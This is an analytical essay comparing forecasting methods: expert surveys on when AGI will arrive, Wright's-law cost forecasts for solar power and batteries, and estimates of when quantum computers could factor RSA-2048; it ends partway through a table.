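| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The newest answers were already more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. Portfolio also reports that the response rate was 10% and that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find people to survey. Researchers at those companies have tended to expect earlier dates, so including too few of them probably makes the medians later.

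Experts in AI are not necessarily experts in forecasting it. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. This makes it less likely that enthusiasts dominated the sample, but it also means that most respondents probably formed their private models quickly.

### Every task in 2047, every occupation in 2116

In all four surveys, the forecast date for machines doing every occupation was more than fifty years later than the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. It should be about the same or earlier, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation, or very nearly every one.

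Researchers can test whether survey forecasts are coherent without waiting for AGI, by comparing answers to related questions. The 2023 respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2047, by AI Impacts' method, but only a 20% chance that it could do every occupation by 2051, by Adamczewski's calculation. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted himself. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views, and the difference must come mostly from the questions.

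Sarma and colleagues interpret the date for occupations as including deployment, but AI Impacts told both groups to think about "feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have ignored the instruction, but neither definition includes deployment.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point to two other differences. Only the people asked about tasks were told beforehand to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations began by estimating dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they thought would be among the last that machines could do. Having just pictured the hardest case, they may have given a later date for all occupations. If so, the people asked about tasks had probably not thought of the hardest cases, and their earlier date is not obviously better.

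Readers mostly see the earlier date, which is the one for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for either milestone, and of those, six gave only the date for tasks and none gave only the date for occupations. He therefore proposed pooling both sets of answers with equal weight, which gives a median of 2073 and a 20% to 80% range of 2048 to 2103. Pooling makes selective quotation harder, but 2073 is a compromise between two incompatible answers, and neither group's answers support it. Adamczewski recommends quoting the two ends of the range instead of the median.

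### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts also varied how people expressed their uncertainty. Half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of arrival within certain numbers of years. Someone with a definite distribution in mind would give answers that fit the same curve either way. These are the median answers in 2023, before any curve fitting:

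| Milestone | Years until even odds | Chance within 20 years | Chance at longer range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every task | 20 | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

The people in the second column gave years, and those in the other two gave probabilities. For every task, the people who gave years reached even odds after 20 years, and those who gave probabilities reached them after 40. With AI Impacts' fitted curves, the figures are 17 and 34 years. The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022.

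The published median of 2047 combines answers from the half of respondents who were asked for years and the half who were asked for probabilities. If AI Impacts had asked everyone for years, the headline date would have been about 2040, compared with about 2057 if it had asked everyone for probabilities. The sample size doesn't reduce this difference. With 1,714 answers, the margin of error around the average curve is narrow, but it only measures how closely another sample of the same researchers would have agreed if asked the same questions.

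Grace and colleagues take the effect of wording as evidence that even the pooled answers are "not an accurate guide". Many respondents may not have had a distribution in mind until someone asked for one. Adamczewski similarly attributes part of the spread in answers to differences between the questions. The middle half of his combined sample gave automation by 2048 a probability of anywhere from 1% to 60%.

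### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

To get more careful answers, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. Each month it asks a standing group a different set of questions about AI. The group includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting geopolitical events. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), participants spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts. These explanations reveal a little more about the participants' models than is known about those of the AI Impacts respondents.

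In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel when AGI would arrive. FRI defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The middle half of the experts' distribution runs from 2039 to 2065.

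These dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which both groups gave an 80% chance. The experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only 0.8 × 50% = 40%. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%, halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065. The unconditional median is therefore in the late 2050s. (This treats the median answers as if they came from one person, so it is approximate.)

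FRI asked the panellists for the chance that more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, and when. This makes it clear how to resolve the question, but the panellists may take years to agree. Ord expects people to take years to agree that AI has crossed a threshold, even after it has.

FRI had misreported the answers to a similar question in its first report. It asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario, and presented the average answer of 23% as the probability of that scenario. The two can be very different, because someone who is certain that progress will be slow may still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. A comment on FRI's *Introducing LEAP* credits titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* model, with an important part in getting the wording corrected.

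Forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. Grace and colleagues give the site's median as 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. In late July 2026, Metaculus's question list showed August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Metaculus uses different definitions from the panel, so the 18-year gap between October 2032 and the panel's 2050 isn't all disagreement about AI. If the 2031 figure came from the stricter Metaculus question, that question's median moved slightly later over a year in which AI progressed faster than most forecasters expected.

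### How the short-range forecasts scored

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall.

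The gap in accuracy between superforecasters and experts seems to have been wider on AI. According to a machine-written summary in the Longterm Wiki, superforecasters gave the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. Even a good forecaster will give the right outcome a low probability if a question has many possible outcomes, so the comparison between the groups is more informative than either figure alone.

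Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared several groups' more recent forecasts with about 18 months of AI progress. It found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd had joined FRI's panel in August 2025, and his own forecasts were also mostly too low, though usually higher than other people's.

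| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
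| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP or employment | Most forecasters: none by now | None by October 2026 |

The biggest miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to validate the proof. Todd himself had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The survey's median date for machines that do every task better than people was 2042, about 12 years before its date for the mathematics problem. These dates don't strictly contradict each other, since even a machine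 better than any mathematician might need years to solve one particular problem, but 12 years seems long.

Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment. This was an easy forecast, because anyone who assumed the economy would carry on as usual got it right. People who expected AGI early could also make the same forecast as people who expected it late. Todd, for example, made it even though he expected rapid progress.

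Many forecasters expected AI to progress slowly and have small economic effects. AI progressed quickly and the effects were still small, so a given advance in benchmark scores must have had less economic effect than these forecasters assumed, or taken longer to have one. Their economic forecasts were right partly because this error offset their underestimate of AI progress.

The missed benchmark and revenue forecasts may amount to a single mistake, because they all depended on whether the faster trend in AI progress since 2024 would continue. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same people might all have been too optimistic. Something similar seems to have happened earlier, since forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both 2016 and later surveys had moved to later dates by 2022 and 2023.

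### From benchmark errors to arrival dates

Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 24 years because it requires a certain amount of further progress. If progress turns out to be twice as fast, the wait should fall to 12 years. But the forecaster could instead keep the original date and conclude that high test scores mean less than they had thought. Either reaction can be reasonable. If AI does very well on a mathematics test and most jobs stay the same, the test probably missed something that the jobs require.

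The surveys give little sign that short-range and long-range forecasts move in a fixed proportion. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents to the AI Impacts surveys moved their dates for 32 specific tasks earlier by an average of one year, but they moved the date when AI could do every task earlier by 13 years and the date when it could do every occupation earlier by 48. From 2016 to 2022, the dates for most of the specific tasks moved later, yet the date when AI could do every task moved a year earlier. Respondents were therefore not basing their dates for human-level AI mainly on their forecasts for individual tasks.

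FRI's panel was inconsistent in this way over a much shorter period. METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the April 2026 survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is 1.2 doublings in about eight months, close to METR's older trend of one every seven months. But the median expert did not expect a horizon of eight hours until 2030, which allows three to four years for the next 1.2 doublings. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028.

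Many experts probably answered the two questions separately, though some may have had a reason to expect such an abrupt slowdown. In May METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours, and from there even the older trend would reach eight hours in early 2027. Expecting a measured trend to slow sharply just beyond the current year, without a particular reason, is an error that bears more directly on arrival dates than a low guess for the next benchmark score, because people who make it are likely to do the same when they forecast AGI.

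The panel has revised its long-range views only slightly. FRI uses a scale on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average level that AI was expected to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. A small change is appropriate if benchmarks are weak evidence about lasting importance. But the panellists may also not have realised yet how far their forecasts had missed.

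Scores on short-range forecasts are a weak basis for weighting the groups' arrival dates. On AI questions, the superforecasters in the tournament apparently did worse than the experts, and Todd found the same for the later forecasts. Weighting by this record would favour the experts. But in 2026 the superforecasters gave earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and the eight-hour time horizon, and the experts' date for the eight-hour horizon already looks too late.

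Todd's account of his own mistakes suggests why so many people made the same ones. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would keep to the faster trend or return to the slower one, so he often forecast something halfway between them. He also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can rise. He now thinks that, on a steady trend, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees a gain of two points and expects two more will forecast far too low a score. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and thinks his forecasts improved.

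Averaging removes only the errors that people don't share, so a larger panel would not have helped with mistakes like these. The AI Impacts surveys show how large shared errors can be. In the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which included the launch of ChatGPT, the median forecast of when machines could do every task moved by 13 years. The wider sample did not cause the change, since the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences held much the same views as everyone else. Thousands of researchers, answering separately, had apparently reacted to the same events. With the two medians 13 years apart, at least one must have been wrong by six years or more, an error that no one could have seen in the narrow margins around the curves.

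The choice of formula still affects how much a shared mistake distorts the forecast. Among the 2023 respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance of machines doing every task by 2033 was 10%, but the mean was 18%, because about one person in seven gave 50% or more. A mixture reflects how high those answers were, while the median would be the same if that minority had all said 11%. If most of the panel has overlooked something, the mixture therefore leaves more probability on the outcome the minority expected, though this doesn't help when nobody on the panel expected that outcome.

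## Forecasting the cost of solar power and other energy technologies

Researchers can test cost forecasts for technologies such as solar panels, batteries and transistors against decades of annual prices, but nobody can yet measure how far off a survey's date for AGI will be. To test a cost forecasting model, a researcher can pick any past year, forecast the prices that followed and compare them with the actual prices. Researchers have done this thousands of times with two very simple models.

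### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law originally concerned the number of transistors on a chip. In the general form that forecasters now use, the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, meaning everything ever made, doubles:

cost = starting cost × (cumulative output ÷ starting output)<sup>−b</sup>

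The percentage is called the learning rate. A learning rate of 20% gives b = 0.32, because 2<sup>−0.32</sup> = 0.8. Suppose a product costs $100 when its makers have produced 1,000 units:

| Cumulative output | Cost | Year, if output doubles every 2 years | Year, if output doubles every 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | $80 | 2 | 4 |
| 4,000 | $64 | 4 | 8 |
| 8,000 | $51 | 6 | 12 |
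| 16,000 | $41 | 8 | 16 |

Halving the cost takes 3.1 doublings, or about 6 years at the faster pace and 12 at the slower one. Predicting a date with Wright's law therefore also requires a forecast of output.

When output doubles at a steady pace, Wright's law and Moore's law predict the same cost curve. For example, if output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls by 10.6% a year. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, report that solar output grew by 44% a year for 30 years, while its cost fell by about 10% a year. Those figures imply a learning rate of about 18%. The predictions differ only when growth in output slows, because Wright's law then predicts a slower fall in cost than Moore's law does.

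*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that Wright's law is only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, and that when one predicts too much progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount. Because their errors are highly correlated, averaging the two laws would help very little. Researchers can measure this correlation, which they can't do for AI timeline models.

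### An error range taken from past errors

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) turned Moore's law into a forecast with an error range. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by an average amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a technology that has a bad year doesn't return to its old trend line. The forecaster starts from the latest price and extends the average past rate of change.

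Such a forecast can be wrong because of future shocks, and because a few years of data give only a rough estimate of the drift. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m is the number of past yearly changes used and τ is the number of years ahead, then

expected squared error = K² × (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the last bracket comes from future shocks and the second from the misestimated drift. The typical error, in multiples of K, is:

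| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 33 past changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 5.9 |

When the record is short, the error soon grows almost in proportion to the forecast horizon, because any mistake in the estimated drift accumulates each year.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, household goods and energy sources. They made hindcasts up to 20 years ahead from every possible starting year, using only the previous six years of prices for each. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

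The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. An unusually good year tended to be followed by another good one, so the shocks were not independent. Farmer and Lafond added one number for this persistence, the same for every technology, and chose the value that best matched the errors. The corrected formula fitted well at nearly every horizon from 1 to 20 years.

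This is slightly weaker evidence than 6,391 independent successes would be, because the forecasts overlap heavily and the correction was estimated and tested on the same data. However, a single number had to fit all twenty forecast horizons, and it could easily have failed to do so.

Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, and the price had been falling by about 10% a year on average, with yearly shocks of about 15%. Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, after inflation. Their formula gives a median of $0.15 for 2030 and an 80% interval of $0.04 to $0.56. Without the correction for persistence, the interval would have been about a quarter narrower and the chance of a higher price about 1%.

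Farmer and Lafond used a single model and pooled its errors across many technologies, so they could tell from the record that their first range was too narrow and by how much. People who blend untested models can't make this kind of correction, because nobody knows the typical errors of the forecasts they combine. Someone who makes a blended AI forecast may suspect that its range is too narrow, but has to guess how much to widen it.

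### Experts against simple trends

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues compared such models with expert elicitation, in which specialists give probability judgements through a structured procedure. They took six energy technologies for which experts had given cost ranges in earlier years, and generated forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws as of various past years. They then checked the experts' and the models' forecasts against actual costs in 2019.

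The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' medians were closer to it. But both methods predicted too little progress for almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policies, markets and public attitudes changed across the energy sector. Tested error ranges don't protect a forecaster from such a change, because it moves the costs of many technologies in the same direction at once.

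Experts on wind power made a similar mistake. According to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, costs fell far more between 2015 and 2020 than a 2015 panel had predicted, and a new panel's forecasts for 2050 were 50% lower than the earlier panel's. Gambhir, a researcher quoted by Quartz, suggests that experts may underestimate declines because they risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar costs have already fallen that fast.

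Forecasts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. The more general problem is that experts give ranges that are too narrow. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, say that reviews of past forecasts often find serious overconfidence, with too many outcomes outside the stated ranges. Meng and colleagues also found that experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 costs than the models did.

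Complicated models have done badly too. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections, made by nine teams, of how fast the cost of building solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%, a rate that would have cut the cost by less than half over the decade. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, or about four-fifths in total. A mixture of all 2,905 projections would have given no probability to the actual rate.

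The teams called these figures projections and built them to compare policies. But many of the models shared assumptions that pushed their results in the same direction, such as a limit on how quickly solar could spread or a floor on its cost. Actual costs have repeatedly fallen below those floors. Way and colleagues think such limits are an important reason for the errors. *Clean technology cost projections* cites recent studies that still find many projections for solar and batteries too pessimistic.

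Much of the case for the simple models comes from a small group of researchers. Farmer also worked on the 2022 forecasts by Way and colleagues, and Way worked on the comparison with experts. But their data and formulas are public, so their results are easier to check than an expert panel's private reasoning.

### The 2022 forecasts against prices in 2025 and 2026

Lafond and others had developed and tested a version of Wright's law with an error range of the same kind. Way and colleagues applied it to solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. In hindcasts, most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% ranges. Electrolysers had a short and volatile record, so their forecasts were less accurate and had much wider ranges. These hindcasts were easier than real forecasting because Way and colleagues gave the model the actual later output,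 so it only had to predict cost.

Their forecasts of the future also give a technology's cost if the world builds a given amount of it, without predicting how much the world will build. In a scenario where fossil fuels disappear from the energy system by about 2050, their 95% range for the cost of solar electricity that year is roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

Since then, solar has done worse than its trend, while batteries have kept up with theirs.

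| | Solar electricity, IRENA | Solar electricity, BloombergNEF | Battery packs, BloombergNEF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | | | $139 |
| 2024 | $43 | about $37 | $115 |
| 2025 | $44 | $39 | $108 |
| 2026, expected | | | $105 |

(Solar costs are per megawatt-hour and battery prices per kilowatt-hour of storage.)

The 2025 figure in the first column comes from Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). The 2024 figure is from PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. The research firm BloombergNEF, whose series Way and colleagues used for solar after 2010, found a 6% rise. A year earlier it had forecast $35, according to PV Tech's *Solar LCOE saw ‘anomalous’ 6% rise between 2024 and 2025* (2026).

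If solar costs had fallen by their usual 10% a year, BloombergNEF's figure would have dropped to about $33. Wright's law also implied a fall, because IRENA counted more than 500 gigawatts of new solar capacity in 2025. If that increased the total capacity ever built by a quarter, a 20% learning rate implies that costs would fall by about 7%.

A year or two of rising prices is consistent with the method's forecasts. With the drift and shocks Farmer and Lafond measured for solar panels, the price should rise in about one year in four, and in two consecutive years about one time in nine. The cost of solar electricity also depends on more than the technology. IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) reports that the cost of building solar plants fell by more than 10% in 2024, but the cost of their electricity rose by 0.6% because of financing, where developers built the plants,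 and how much power the plants produced.

Dardour and colleagues expect a longer-lasting slowdown. They say the costs of solar and onshore wind have begun to stabilise as the technologies mature, and they expect slower declines until 2035. It is too early to tell from the data whether they are right. By Farmer and Lafond's figures, there was about a one in twenty chance that panel prices would stay flat from 2013 to 2030, so a two-year stall proves very little. The method has to be tested on the pooled record of many technologies, because a single technology can stray a long way from its trend without contradicting the method.

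Battery prices have fallen faster. They fell by an average of 12% a year over the two years to 2025, using figures for 2023 and 2024 from Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). McKerracher, head of clean transport at BloombergNEF, puts the 2010 price at $1,474 per kilowatt-hour, so the average fall since then is 16% a year. Way and colleagues put the long-run trend for batteries near 10% a year. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the latest fall to too many factories, fierce competition and a cheaper battery chemistry.

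Dardour and colleagues report that the installed cost of complete storage systems for power grids fell by close to 30% in 2025. For battery packs, however, EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025) gives an expected price of $105 in 2026, a much smaller drop than usual.

### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not clearly fallen. They judged this from each technology's whole record, including years a forecaster would not yet have seen. Their results therefore show how well the method works for technologies whose costs turn out to fall, but not how often a new technology's costs fall.

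Way and colleagues say that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, because equipment has improved only enough to offset deposits becoming harder to reach. Capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Ideas that never reached the market have no price record, so they can't appear in a database of technology costs.

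In the 1970s, nuclear power's output grew about as fast as solar's has since, but its cost rose by a factor of two or three. A forecaster who assumed that growing output always lowers cost would have been badly wrong, but could have noticed the rise by extending nuclear power's own cost record.

For a young technology, the record may be too short to tell which group it belongs to. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers, shows that forecasters who assume the same learning rate can still get very different costs, depending, for example, on whether they assume a company learns only from its own kind of electrolyser or from every kind. AI forecasters are closer to this position, with several defensible models and too little data to choose between them.

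CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* points out that experts are often the only source at that stage, but they may do better when asked about a technology's characteristics rather than its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then estimate its rate of progress from how quickly similar technologies became cheaper. In a check on solar panels, onshore wind and plants that concentrate sunlight, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs.

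### What an AI forecast can borrow

The price of computation is the part of an AI forecast that suits this method best, because it has a long record and belongs to a family of technologies that Farmer and Lafond tested. The cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year over 38 years, with yearly shocks of about 24%. Their formula gives a median ten-year forecast of 150 times as many transistors per dollar, with an 80% interval of 34 to 650 times. Each end of that interval is about three years of average progress from the median.

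Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors forecast assumed a fixed rate of improvement, with computation per dollar doubling every two and a half years. Judging by how shocks vary with the rate of improvement across the 53 technologies, the method would have given her assumption a sound 80% range of about a factor of four either way after ten years. But effective compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year in her forecast, so an error of a factor of four would move the forecast date by only about a year.

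Algorithmic progress affected it much more and is harder to treat in this way. Farmer and Lafond warn that forecasters need a unit whose meaning stays the same over time, which is hard to find even for televisions because their quality has improved so much. The computation needed to reach a fixed test result is such a unit, but tests soon become too easy to be of interest, so each record is short. Researchers could still pool the records from many tests, make hindcasts one or two years ahead and measure the errors. This would give forecasters an error range for the near future, but not for twenty years ahead.

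Companies and governments decide how much to spend on AI, just as they decide how many solar plants to build. A forecaster could follow Way and colleagues and publish a separate date for each level of spending. Readers could then see how much the date depends on the technology and how much on investment.

A cost forecast gives a date once there is a known threshold. In Farmer and Lafond's example, solar panels compete with a technology that costs a third as much and isn't improving, and solar becomes cheaper after a median of 11 years. If the rival's price never changes, their formula gives a 10% chance that solar is cheaper after 5 years and a 90% chance after about 32. This range is as lopsided as many AI timelines, although it rests on 33 years of prices, a tested method and a visible threshold. For AI, the threshold is the amount of computation or the level of ability that a milestone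 requires, which can't be estimated from the records of other technologies.

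## Forecasting when quantum computers will break encryption

Unlike AI forecasters, forecasters of quantum computing can calculate a threshold, the size of machine needed to break encryption, and compare it with how fast machines are growing. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. This would break RSA, a widely used form of encryption that is secure only while factoring is hard. The usual milestone is a quantum computer that can factor a 2,048-bit RSA key, a number of about 617 digits.

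### Physical and logical qubits

A quantum computer stores information in error-prone physical qubits, such as tiny superconducting circuits. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (Nasir and Ahmad, 2026) lists large superconducting chips with error rates of 3 to 5 in every 1,000 two-qubit operations. Factoring a 2,048-bit number takes billions of operations, so engineers plan to use error correction, which spreads the information in one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. The leading scheme for superconducting chips, the surface code, works only if the error rate is below about 1%, and it needs fewer physical qubits as the rate falls further.

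Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, used this relationship to combine the number of qubits and the error rate into one index. Their index divides a machine's physical qubits by the number it would need for each logical qubit:

physical qubits per logical qubit = (4 × log(√10 × p ÷ 10<sup>−18</sup>) ÷ log(0.01 ÷ p) + 1)²

Here p is the physical error rate, 0.01 is the 1% threshold and 10<sup>−18</sup> is the error rate they would accept in a logical qubit. They assumed, from estimates available at the time, that breaking RSA-2048 would require about 4,100 logical qubits.

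| Error rate | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Physical qubits for 4,100 logical ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4% | 26,500 | 109 million |
| 0.1% | 4,000 | 16 million |
| 0.01% | 900 | 3.7 million |

Reducing the error rate from 0.4% to 0.1% helps as much as building nearly seven times as many qubits.

### Extrapolating the hardware

Sevilla and Riedel collected data on 39 superconducting machines from 2007 to 2020. They kept only the machines that had set a record for qubit count or error rate, and fitted an exponential trend to each set of records. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeated this on 1,000 random resamples of the data. A typical resample contained only 11 records for qubit count and 6 for error rate.

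The median date for breaking RSA-2048 was early 2050, with a 90% range from mid-2039 to mid-2058. The median date for reaching a score of 1 on the index, roughly the start of scalable quantum computing, was early 2030, with a 90% range from early 2026 to early 2033.

Sevilla and Riedel considered the model optimistic because it assumed that both trends would continue and that designers could improve both quantities at once. Its probabilities did not exactly match their own beliefs. They also found that the forecast date depended heavily on modelling choices. For example, using only data from 2014 onwards made it substantially earlier.

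In a hindcast, the model used earlier data to predict ten later records, and nine fell within its 90% ranges. This is weak support for the forecast, because the ten comparisons covered only four different years and breaking encryption requires an index value about 650,000 times the 2019 record of 0.0063.

Hardware has not clearly improved faster than the forecast since then. According to ScienceAlert's *Quantum Computers Could Break Encryption Far Sooner Than We Realized*, IBM unveiled a 120-qubit chip in late 2025. If its error rate were 0.3%, about the best on Nasir and Ahmad's list of large chips, it would score 0.008. A score rising steadily from the 2019 record to 1 in early 2030 would have passed 0.1 by that time. The comparison is rough, because companies report error rates in different ways and the model combines records that different machines may have set.

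The model's 90% range left out uncertainty about the requirement. Sevilla and Riedel treated the requirement as fixed and the growth rates as uncertain, the reverse of Cotra's approach.

### The requirement falls twentyfold

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking 2048-bit RSA encryption would take 20 million physical qubits. It assumed an error rate of 0.1%, a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its neighbours, and a microsecond for each round of error correction. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) made the same assumptions but lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits, although the calculation would take most of a week instead of eight hours.

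Part of the saving came from a discovery that few people had expected. Researchers had widely assumed that factoring an n-bit number needs at least n logical qubits, because the intermediate results are that long. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to work with short approximations instead. Their method needed about 2 trillion of the most expensive operations, called Toffoli gates, and Gidney reduced this to 6.5 billion. His version uses about 1,400 logical qubits, compared with about 6,200 in 2019. He also found room for them on a smaller machine by storing the idle ones more densely:

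| Part of the machine | Logical qubits | Physical qubits each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense storage | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Ordinary storage | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Computing area | | | 170,352 |
| Whole machine | | | 897,864 |

Nobody had proved the supposed minimum of n logical qubits, which resembles the cost floors that energy modellers assumed for solar power. A forecaster who relied on this minimum would have been too confident that the requirement would stay the same.

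Security MEA's *Quantum Advances Accelerate the Path to Q‑Day* estimates that the drop in required qubits from 20 million to 1 million brings the milestone about seven years closer if qubit counts double every 18 months. A similar correction applies to Sevilla and Riedel's forecast. Their median path takes 20 years to go from 1 to 4,100 on the index, doubling about every 20 months. At an error rate of 0.1%, their requirement equals 16 million physical qubits. Replacing that with 1 million removes four doublings and moves the median from 2050 to about 2043.

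From 2019 to 2025, the number of qubits required halved about every 17 months. If a forecaster starts with a machine of 120 qubits in late 2026, ignores error rates and doubles the number every 18 months, the machine reaches 1 million qubits in about 2046. If the requirement also keeps halving every 17 months, the machine has enough qubits in about 2036. As with algorithmic progress in Cotra's forecast, the date depends heavily on how fast the methods improve. That improvement may not continue, since Gidney saw no way to reduce the requirement another tenfold without changing his assumptions about the hardware.

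For a given set of hardware assumptions, the lowest known requirement for breaking encryption can only fall, because the old method still works after someone finds a better one. A forecaster who treats the latest figure as a best guess rather than an upper limit will therefore tend to forecast too late a date, unless the hardware assumptions are too generous. Estimates of the computation needed for transformative AI have no such upper limit, because nobody has a method that is known to work, however much computation is available.

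### The estimates of 2026

Several groups changed the hardware assumptions in 2026. In *The Pinnacle Architecture*, Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) reduced the requirement to below 100,000 qubits by using codes that pack many logical qubits into one block. These codes need connections between qubits that are not neighbours. Google's quantum group objects in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) that each qubit would need ten connections, and that the codes have not been extensively simulated and lack efficient decoders. The group thinks a larger but simpler machine is probably easier to build.

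*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses atoms instead of superconducting circuits, and operations on atoms are typically a hundred to a thousand times slower. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, 2026) uses superconducting qubits designed to suppress bit-flips, one of the two main kinds of error, and assumes that bit-flips never happen.

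| Hardware | Physical qubits for RSA-2048 | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superconducting grid, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
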